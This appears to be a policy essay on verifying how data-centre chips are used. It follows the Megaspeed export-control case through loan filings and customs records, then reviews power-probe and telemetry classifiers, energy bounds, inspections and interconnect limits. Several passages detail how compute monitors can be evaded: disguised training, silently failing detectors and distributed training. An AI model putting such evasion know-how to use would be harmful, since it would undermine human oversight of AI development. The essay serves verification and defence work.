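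The newspaper started with trade records. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary, says the database ImportGenius showed that most of Megaspeed's chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company. Megaspeed sent them to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and apparently served customers in China from there. Serving those customers remotely was not necessarily illegal, but sending the chips to China without a US licence would have been, and US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had done so.

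In September 2024 an official from BIS, the US export-control agency, visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the New York Times article, reports that Nvidia equipment there was still in its original boxes. Officials worried that the company might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

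Equipment still in boxes is weak evidence of diversion because a growing company always has some. If Megaspeed had spent $2 billion evenly over a year and needed one to two months to install each delivery, as CoreWeave does, it would always have had $170–330 million of equipment not yet in service. A large order arriving all at once would have left even more in boxes for a while. An inspector could check by recording the serial numbers and returning a few months later to see whether the same machines were running.

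Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a report that Nvidia had asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in Southeast Asia and check that they still had the servers they had bought.

Reporters also visited the addresses linked to Megaspeed. They found a data centre and a shopping centre in Malaysia, a sparsely occupied office in Singapore and a derelict shop outside Kuala Lumpur. The shop and the office prove little, since a company that leases its data halls needs few offices, but a business with $2 billion of hardware should be able to show where its engineers work.

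A potentially more serious claim is that Megaspeed had imported far more Nvidia hardware than its usage could explain. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data stoking China diversion concerns* repeats this claim from a December 2025 report. A verifier would look for this kind of gap, but the account is second-hand, and chips in transit or awaiting installation would also be missing from usage data. The article also says Malaysia's trade ministry had seen no clear evidence of violations.

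Nvidia and Megaspeed both rejected the suspicions. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of chips going to China, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed said it complied with all applicable rules, including US export controls. Nvidia's visits are relevant evidence, but Nvidia had sold most or all of the hardware in question, and a different result would have embarrassed it.

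### What the US government has and has not established

Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official chronology, from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments:

- In 2024, US authorities opened an investigation into possible export-control violations.
- In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
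- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list.
- The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six connected companies to its Entity List, citing a risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorized users. The companies now need a licence to receive US goods, and officials will normally refuse it. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that listing is a trade measure and does not in itself prove a crime.

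Some public statements have gone beyond the evidence. US Senator Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary in October 2025 about "yet another case of diversion" while the investigation was still open (Cotton, 2025). The joint statement of November 2026 was more careful, with a promise to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Megaspeed still says its business is lawful.

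*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report, cites company filings showing that Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Speedmatrix pledged its whole business as security. Its accounts show assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024, which is consistent with chip purchases of about $2 billion. The loan gave an Alibaba company a financial interest in the fleet, but it doesn't show that Alibaba used the chips. Apex is among the companies the Commerce Department listed. Alibaba calls the listing an error and says Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips.

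### What the Shanghai loan filings add

In November 2026 reporters found restricted chips in a Chinese data centre through documents that borrowers had prepared for lenders. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carries Bloomberg's account of the Yangtze River Delta Project, a large site in Shanghai linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack, with 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a 96 million yuan loan (about $14 million).

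The loan filing gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered it in a public warranty database, which identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, and returned a matching model name. Gigabyte declined to say who had originally bought the rack. The warranty record shows that Gigabyte made such a rack, but the evidence for its location is the loan filing. The filing is probably reliable on this point, because a borrower who pledged a machine it did not have would be deceiving its bank.

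A second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips, but gave no serial numbers for the H200 servers. According to customs data, Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025, described as "storage chassis". Its product code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 per unit was far too high for a storage chassis but normal for a server with Nvidia's older Hopper chips. At that price, the shipment would have contained about 42 servers.

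The links to Megaspeed are based on business records and reported ownership. Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the Shanghai project as its largest data centre, without naming the country. NeXPower, a Tokyo company, owns 83.3% of Kezhan, and the Chinese business news outlet Caixin reported that Alice Huang controls NeXPower.

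None of these links proves that Megaspeed sent chips to Shanghai, and Bloomberg says it has no evidence that the company did. The servers could have come through other buyers. Gupta notes in *Nvidia Blackwell servers identified at Shanghai data center tied to Megaspeed founder* that the filings do not show how the equipment reached the site or whether the shipments had US approval.

The documents also do not show what the chips were for. The rack and the 32 H200 servers would draw about 0.6 MW in total, far too little for a frontier training run. But the documents cover only hardware that the companies pledged as collateral for loans, so the site could hold much more.

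Reuters found a larger number of machines in a credit registry run by China's central bank. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* reports that companies tied to Huang's family and associates had pledged up to 764 servers and computing modules. The registry does not show whether these machines contained banned chips, or how and when they entered China.

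Mint's *Who is behind China's $270 million AI server network?* adds that one arrangement covered 128 servers with eight GPUs each, worth up to $450,000 per server. The registry also listed more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 network cards at the Shanghai site. H100 servers usually have about one such card per GPU, so these would be enough for roughly 10,000 GPUs. The main leasing company had pledged up to 512 servers, or 4,096 GPUs if each held eight. The extra cards may have been spares or storage connections, or the site may have had servers that nobody pledged. The cards are more interesting than the servers to a verifier concerned with training because they suggest that somebody planned to link thousands of accelerators.

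### Which records exposed the customers and the hardware?

The table sets out what each kind of record contributed.

| Record | What it showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale's prospectus | One customer provided most of the revenue | The customer's name |
| Macquarie loan agreement | Spring's contract, and 2,304 B200s in Norway | Spring's owner and what it ran |
| Trade database | Megaspeed's purchases and its main supplier | Where the chips went after delivery |
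| US visit to the Malaysian site | Nvidia equipment still in boxes | Whether the equipment stayed there |
| Loan filings and a serial number in Shanghai | A GB300 rack pledged by a company at the site | How the rack got there and who used it |
| Company registers and accounts | Ownership links, loans and the size of the assets | Whether anyone broke the law |

Loan papers were more precise than the prospectus because a lender needs to know exactly what it can seize and which customer will pay the borrower. A company selling shares has to warn investors that it depends on a few customers, but it may be able to omit their names. Operators often borrow against their chips, so a verifier who can ask for only one set of documents should probably ask for the loan agreements, which can list the chips, the site and the main customer together.

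Lenders also have a reason to keep checking their clients after making a loan. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reports that banks including Citigroup and Standard Chartered began a wide review of their data-centre clients after the November rule. But banks mostly care about repayment and their own legal risk. In Shanghai, lenders accepted restricted chips as security, and Bloomberg concluded that some of them knew such hardware was entering China. A bank outside the reach of US law may have little reason to object.

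All of these methods work only if the operator borrowed money, imported hardware through recorded channels, or tried to sell shares. An operator that paid in cash and never sought outside investors would leave much less for a reporter to find. These cases also include only customers who were found, so they can't be used to estimate how often such searches succeed.

### Did electricity data play any part?

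Electricity data contributed almost nothing to the public discoveries. In Nscale's case it could not have helped, because 2,304 B200s would draw the same 5–6 MW whether the tenant belonged to ByteDance or to a Norwegian company doing the same work.

The only useful energy figure came from construction plans for the Shanghai site. Bloomberg compared the planned computing power with the planned energy supply and found that Chinese chips, such as Huawei's, would have great difficulty reaching that ratio. For example, a 100 MW site of H100s has a peak speed of about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in the 16-bit format. Chips that are half as efficient would need 200 MW to reach that speed, so they could not fulfill a plan for the same speed from 100 MW. The comparison points to the kind of chip the planners had in mind, but it does not show that they obtained any.

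Power figures also cast doubt on a local media report that the site's designers had planned for as many as 800,000 servers. If these were all eight-GPU H100 servers, they would need about 9 GW, nearly nine times as much as the largest AI data centre of November 2026. Either most of them would have to be ordinary servers, or the number was an ambition that had little to do with what the site would hold.

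Electricity readings could have been much more useful in the Megaspeed investigation, where the question was whether the chips were in the declared buildings. At $264,108 to $450,000 per eight-GPU server, $2 billion buys between 4,400 and 7,600 servers. At 1.4 kW per GPU, those servers would draw 50–85 MW when busy. If idle chips use 30% of full power, even an unused fleet would draw at least 15 MW once installed and switched on. These estimates are slightly high because some of the money would have gone on networking.

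If the Malaysian and Indonesian halls together had drawn only 5 MW for months, most of the chips must have been switched off, still in boxes, or somewhere else. A steady draw of 60 MW would have removed most of the suspicion of large-scale diversion, if the halls had no other tenants. Nvidia's statement that Megaspeed ran small-scale cloud services is hard to reconcile with the purchases, since 50 MW is close to CoreWeave's entire active power at the end of 2023.

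The companies best placed to see a data centre's power use may know little about its customers. Cronica Web's *Centros de datos respaldados por capital privado en EE. UU*, a Spanish version of a Financial Times story, reports that American private equity firms had invested in Malaysian data centres with ByteDance as a tenant. Some of the firms did not know whether ByteDance was using the sites to get access to advanced Nvidia chips. One executive described the business as providing a building with electricity and cooling, and said what was on the servers was not the investor's concern.

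## What can measurements on the chips and an inspection settle?

The loan papers and trade records in the Nscale and Megaspeed cases identified chips, customers and owners, but not what the chips were doing. A verifier with access to the building can learn more. In experiments published in 2026, researchers who measured individual chips could tell training from other work about 97–98% of the time. The same measurements give poor estimates of how much computing a chip has done, and nobody has tried them across a whole data centre. Inspectors can determine how many chips a site has and how they are connected, and can re-run a sample of the declared work to confirm that it is real. All of these methods work better for render farms and chatbot services than for rental clouds, whose operators do not hold their customers' code.

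### Telling training from other work on one chip

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings per second. Of these, 510 covered training with 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, 170 covered inference with the same models, and 250 covered 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

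Their classifier first decides whether a recording shows AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. It uses the shape of the signal and ignores its strength. It labelled 97% of recordings correctly in tests on models it had not seen while learning. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

Training stands out mainly because the current briefly drops when the chip updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic circuits have less to do. Inference has no such step. The classifier still reached 95% with 38,000 readings per second, so a verifier would probably not need a faster recorder.

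Rendering was not among the 25 non-AI workloads, most of which were basic operations such as sorting, copying memory and multiplying matrices. The 97% is therefore not evidence that the method can tell training from film rendering. The inference recordings covered only prefill (reading prompts), not decode (writing answers).

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier that separates AI training from other work, including rendering. It uses telemetry, the readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. The researchers sampled nine of these readings once per second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of the 185 non-AI runs, 36 were rendering or video processing. On 30-second stretches, the classifier was 98.2% accurate, and it wrongly flagged about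 3% of non-training stretches as training.

Rahman and Tajdari do not report the classifier's accuracy on rendering separately, but their totals imply a minimum. Rendering and video made up about 7% of the runs that were not training. If the runs were of similar length, an overall error rate of 3% means that the classifier got at least half of the rendering right, and probably much more.

The method also worked on new hardware. After learning from eight GPU models, the classifier recognized ordinary work on the ninth more than 99% of the time. However, it needs measurements taken over time. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 inference set-ups had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training, so a single measurement of that balance could not have distinguished them from training.

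Unlike an outside probe, telemetry relies on software under the operator's control to report the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that a verifier would need tamper-proof hardware to trust these readings, and nobody has built it yet. They also tested nothing larger than one server with eight GPUs, and they did not test a service that answers many users at once, which is what an operator who declares a chatbot would be running.

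When the researchers disguised their training, detectors that had not seen the disguise in advance still caught most of it, but only about 40–90% of the kind hardest to detect. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the disguises cut training speed by 28–69%.

### Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work

A verifier can also make a narrower check, which is whether a chip's supply current looks as it does when the chip runs the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of current readings. He fitted a detector only to recordings of an idle chip and of the permitted work, a small language model reading prompts and writing answers, so it needed no examples of AI training. The detector scores each five-second stretch by how much it differs from those recordings, and raises an alarm when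 three of five consecutive stretches exceed a threshold.

With complete recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 periods of undeclared training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, and typically did so within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

An alarm from this detector means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When Kimpson ran non-AI programs that were not in the recordings, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. The detector suits a chatbot service that runs a few models all year, but not a GPU marketplace or an on-demand cloud, because the operator cannot list in advance what its renters will run.

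The check depends on good recordings, and Kimpson found that bad ones can make it fail either obviously or silently. When he left the idle chip out of the recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, so an inspector would soon notice the problem. The detector learns what permitted work looks like from one set of recordings and sets its threshold using another. When the second set contained a kind of work missing from the first, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 periods of training. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so the failure was silent. Recordings that contained some training had the same effect.

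A verifier therefore can't take the absence of flags as a sign that no training is happening. Kimpson advises inspectors to be present when the operator makes the recordings, and to spread them over several days. A detector based on recordings from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors should also run some known training from time to time to check that the detector flags it. That would have exposed the detector based on incomplete recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It would not expose every corrupted detector, so the test runs should resemble the work that the verifier is worried about.

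### What happens with thousands of chips

All three experiments concern one chip or one server, and at a big site even small error rates would produce many false alarms. If 3% of the 71,000 H100s at an honest 100 MW site looked like training at any moment, about 2,100 chips would always be under suspicion. Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, applied to every chip, would produce about 8,000 alarms per hour, though that rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event.

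A frontier run uses thousands of chips at once, so the verifier can look for large groups of chips that are flagged together. This only helps if the errors are independent, and chips that do the same honest work may all cause the same mistake. Kimpson tried two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on his own recordings. One labelled 2.4% of the prompt-reading stretches as training, and the other labelled 100% of them. If an operator sets aside a tenth of its chips for reading prompts, which is a normal way to run a chatbot, the second version could flag all of those 7,100 chips. Kimpson's equipment differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's, so this is not a fair test of their original result, but a verifier's equipment would differ too.

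Clamping a probe to every chip would also be expensive, so random sampling is more practical. If an undeclared run used 10% of a site's chips, probes on 50 randomly chosen chips would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one chip used in the run.

### Why recognizing the work does not show how much there is

A classifier labels a chip's work as training or inference, but it doesn't count operations, which is what a limit on training restricts. A chip correctly labeled as training may be running a small fine-tuning job. A chip correctly labeled as inference may be doing far more inference than the operator declared, perhaps to make training data.

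Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies a great deal, which makes it difficult to count operations from energy use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. The number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, since an operation on 32-bit numbers uses much more energy than one on 8-bit numbers. The values being multiplied changed it by a further factor of about 1.9.

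They used these measurements to calculate the largest amount of undeclared computing that an energy reading cannot rule out. They express it as a share of the work the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, so a result of 1 means that a whole machine's worth of computing could go unnoticed. The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran, and goes like this:

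- The operator declares a number of operations in a 16-bit format. Each uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).
- The verifier can't tell where in that range the true figure lies, so it has to accept any reading up to the level that 2.19 would produce. If the true figure was 1.10, then 1.09 picojoules per declared operation remain unexplained.
- The chip's idle power is also uncertain, by 41.2 W, which adds to the unexplained energy.
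- Dividing the unexplained energy by the lowest cost of an extra operation, 0.51 picojoules, gives the largest number of extra operations that the energy could have paid for.
- The extra operations must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. On an A100, 8-bit operations run at up to twice the speed of 16-bit ones.

If *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, the two limits are:

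energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − *h*) × 2

The 0.26 comes from the uncertainty in idle power. The hidden work can't exceed the smaller of the two limits. When little work is declared, the energy limit is tighter because there is little legitimate energy use to be uncertain about. At 10% declared work, it allows about 0.47. When the machine is fully busy, the time limit is zero. The worst case is in between, at *h* = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. This can be larger than 1 because the extra operations may use the faster format.

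The figure of 1.16 is cautious because it puts every uncertain quantity at its extreme at once, which perhaps no real program can do. The researchers therefore also ran a practical test, matching the total energy of an honest run while doing extra work worth 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for a verifier with only a power meter and the declared format is between 0.41 and 1.16.

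The verifier can shrink the figure by learning more. Each row of the table adds to the knowledge in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows | Largest hidden work | Why it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use and the declared number format | 1.16 | – |
| Energy per declared operation, from re-running the work at the same clock speed | 0.34 | The range of 1.09 picojoules shrinks to about 0.05 |
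| Any hidden work would resemble the language-model calculations tested | 0.071 | The cheapest extra operation costs 2.53 picojoules instead of 0.51 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so it never drew as little as a cold one | 0.059 | The uncertainty in idle power falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W |

The figures in the lower rows depend on several conditions. Re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for determining it is ready to use. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the figure stays close to 1. The 0.05 is partly an assumption. Energy use differed by only 2–3% between A100s of the same model, but the researchers did not compare different chip models. The third row is based on two versions of one layer from a small model, and other useful work might need less energy.

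They also do not extend the result from one device to a whole site. Suppose the same shares applied to a 100 MW site of H100s. Real training runs reach about 35% of peak speed, so a share of 0.34 could hide about as many operations as a full-time training run. At 0.059, the hidden work could reach 10²⁶ operations in about nine months. That would take four weeks at a 1 GW site and nearly eight years at a 10 MW site. Even with far better access than any verifier has today, power readings could not exclude a frontier run at the largest sites.

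### What inspectors can count

Verifiers can get much of what they need with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart say that as soon as governments allowed it, inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there.

Inspectors would count the accelerators first because every other estimate depends on that number. They can record each accelerator's model and serial number and compare the list with purchase records and the site's power. A 100 MW site would hold about 8,900 eight-GPU servers, so they would probably check the number of racks and open a random sample. The chip model can be enough to settle some declarations, since a render farm would not use thousands of accelerators without ray-tracing hardware.

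The interconnect limits the size of any conventional training job. Inspectors can trace the cables and count the network cards and switches to see how many accelerators share one fast network.

A training site's storage usually contains a long series of checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that the developer saves as the run progresses. For a model with a trillion parameters, 24 checkpoints would take up about 48 terabytes. Finding a series of checkpoints is strong evidence of past training, but finding none is only weak evidence against it because files can be deleted.

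Job logs should account for the time of every chip, including idle time, and larger sites need more complete logs. At 35% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 80 million H100-hours, which is 13% of a year's chip-hours at a 100 MW site but only 1.3% at a 1 GW site. If the logs are true, an operator that accounts for 90% of its chip-hours over the year has ruled out such a run at 100 MW. At 1 GW, the remaining 10% would be enough for several such runs.

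Inspectors can test the logs by picking hours at random and comparing the entries with the power readings for the same hours. If 5% of the entries were false and a check could expose each of them, checking 60 entries at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

Inspectors can also talk to the staff. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblower programmes as simple and well established, but of unclear effectiveness, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Questions about daily work are probably still useful, since people who run a render farm should be able to explain which production is late and why.

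### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Logs show what the operator says it ran. To find out whether that is true, the verifier can take some of the entries at random, run the same work again and compare the results. Baker and colleagues describe how to do this for each type of work:

- For inference, the verifier re-runs a sample of the recorded prompts on the declared model and compares the answers.
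- For training, it starts from one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next one and checks that it arrives at the same parameters.
- For other programs that process many separate items, it repeats the calculation for a sample of items.

Rendering fits the last case very well because each frame is a separate job. Renderers choose the directions of many rays at random, but running the same software with the same scene and starting value for the random numbers should give a nearly identical image.

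AI work is harder to repeat exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time and different chips round differently. Baker and colleagues think operators could remove this variation for inference with little overhead. For training, the variation seems small compared with the differences a false declaration would cause, but only a few experiments have tested this.

A verifier can also re-run a job to measure how much energy it needs. These measurements would replace some of the least certain numbers in the verifier's calculation, such as the energy per chatbot request. The verifier could re-run 1,000 requests from the operator's records under similar conditions, then multiply the average energy per request by the total number of requests. For a render farm, it could measure the energy per frame.

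Re-running 0.1% of the work at a 100 MW site needs only about 71 H100s, which together draw 0.1 MW.

Besides checking that the results match, the verifier has to confirm that the declared job needed as much computing as the operator claims, because an exaggerated figure would account for chip-hours that were actually free for other work. Baker and colleagues describe ways to look for exaggeration, such as inspecting the code for calculations that serve no purpose, and say this is among the harder parts of the problem. They estimate that AI chips run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the workload, so a verifier can't assume a typical value.

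### Limiting the links between groups of chips

A verifier could restrict a site's interconnect instead of working out what its chips are doing. The site could then answer text prompts but not train a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only a very slow link to the outside. They consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code.

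A rough calculation shows why it could work. A group of 128 H100s draws about 180 kW, enough to write about 150 short answers per second at 0.34 Wh each. That is 0.3 megabytes (MB) of text per second. An outside link of 10 MB per second, a figure chosen here for illustration, could easily carry it, even with much longer prompts. Sending 2 terabytes, a full set of results for a model with a trillion parameters, would take more than two days over the same link, and conventional training needs many thousands of such exchanges. On its own, a group this size would need about 70 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

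Traffic on such a slow link would also be easier to record. Baker and colleagues point out that recording the traffic between ordinary AI servers is difficult, because a link that carries 100 gigabytes per second fills a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A link limited to 10 MB per second carries less than 1 terabyte in a day, so a verifier could keep a copy of everything that passes through it.

The limit causes problems for honest operators too. Loading a new trillion-parameter model through the link would take more than two days, so inspectors would have to supervise some faster way of updating models. An image service would need a faster link, which would be a weaker barrier to training. At 1.2 Wh and about 2 MB per image, a group of 128 H100s would send about 80 MB per second.

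Distributed training, in which groups of chips in different places work on one model, weakens the limit more seriously. Researchers have cut the traffic 500-fold on small models. The same cut here would shrink the 2 terabytes to 4 gigabytes, which the 10 MB-per-second link could carry in under seven minutes. That is still very slow for a step that takes about a second in an ordinary run, but methods that also exchange results less often would reduce the delay further. If this ever worked for a frontier model, inspectors would have to lower the limit, and a low enough limit would slow down text services as well.

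Distributed training also makes it harder to ignore small sites. Scher and Thiergart mention that 5,000 chips could be part of a larger run, and 5,000 H100s need only about 7 MW.

### What an inspector should find for each declared use

The table lists what an inspector could expect to see and test at an honest site. The entries follow from how each business works.

| Declared use | Chips and network | Storage and logs | Work to re-run |
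|---|---|---|---|
| GPU marketplace or on-demand cloud | Many separate servers, with few large groups on one fast network | Renters' own files, and start and stop times for many short rentals | Only with each renter's consent |
| Neocloud | Thousands of accelerators on one network, assigned to named tenants | Cluster assignments that last months or years | Only with the tenant's consent |
| Render farm | CPU servers or graphics cards, with fast links to storage | Scene files, many versions of each shot and a job for every frame | A sample of frames |
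| Chatbot service | Groups large enough to hold the declared models | A few finished models and a steady stream of outside requests | A sample of prompts |

Rendering is the easiest of the three explanations to confirm. A render farm's hardware is often distinctive, its output is visible, and an inspector can re-render any frame. A one-day visit might be enough to reject a false declaration, for example if the inspector found thousands of GPUs networked together but few images in storage.

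A chatbot service takes longer to check because its hardware can look the same as a training cluster's. The inspector must rely on the request records, the sample of repeated prompts and the share of chip-hours that these account for. Chips doing inference for the operator's own model development would pass this check unless the request records also showed who received the answers.

Rental clouds are the hardest to check. The inspector can establish the size of each connected group of chips and which tenant has it, which settles whether any tenant could carry out a frontier run. To learn what a tenant does with the chips, the inspector has to ask the tenant. Limiting the links between chips would not help much either, since many neocloud customers pay for large connected clusters. If a site has only small tenants, the inspector could complete the inspection with the network plan and the tenants'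 ownership records. If it has one very large tenant, the inspection has to cover both the cloud company and the tenant.

### Access and confidentiality

Each method requires the operator to give up some privacy or access. Power meters at the edge of the site reveal the least. Probes on individual chips require inspectors to open servers, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the inspecting authority to need people on site more or less continuously. Fast probes can also reveal more than the type of work. Other researchers have recovered the structure of AI models from a GPU's magnetic signals, so a developer would have good reason to object if the raw recordings left the building. Once-a-second telemetry contains much less detail, and Rahman and Tajdari present it as protecting privacy.

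Re-running work is the most intrusive check, because the verifier's computers need the model, the code and the data. A developer's unreleased model may be worth billions of dollars, and rival governments would want it. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to protect it. One is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have examined and guard together. It repeats the work using the operator's files and releases only a short verdict. The other is Confidential Computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data encrypted and lets only approved programs use it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state, and call a computing facility that all parties trust "a tall order".

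Customers may not want their data inspected. A chatbot company has to store its users' messages for a time, some of them private, so that a verifier can rerun a sample of prompts. A rental cloud would need a contract clause allowing it to let anyone examine a tenant's work. Film studios guard unreleased scenes closely, but a render farm could offer frames from films already in cinemas.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of development, and Baker and colleagues largely agreed in 2025. Both groups think that inspectors can make up for some of the missing technology with more physical access or more contact with staff. For now, an agreement would have to rely mainly on chip counts, network plans, logs and interviews. Inspectors could re-run only the work that the operator or its customer is willing to show.
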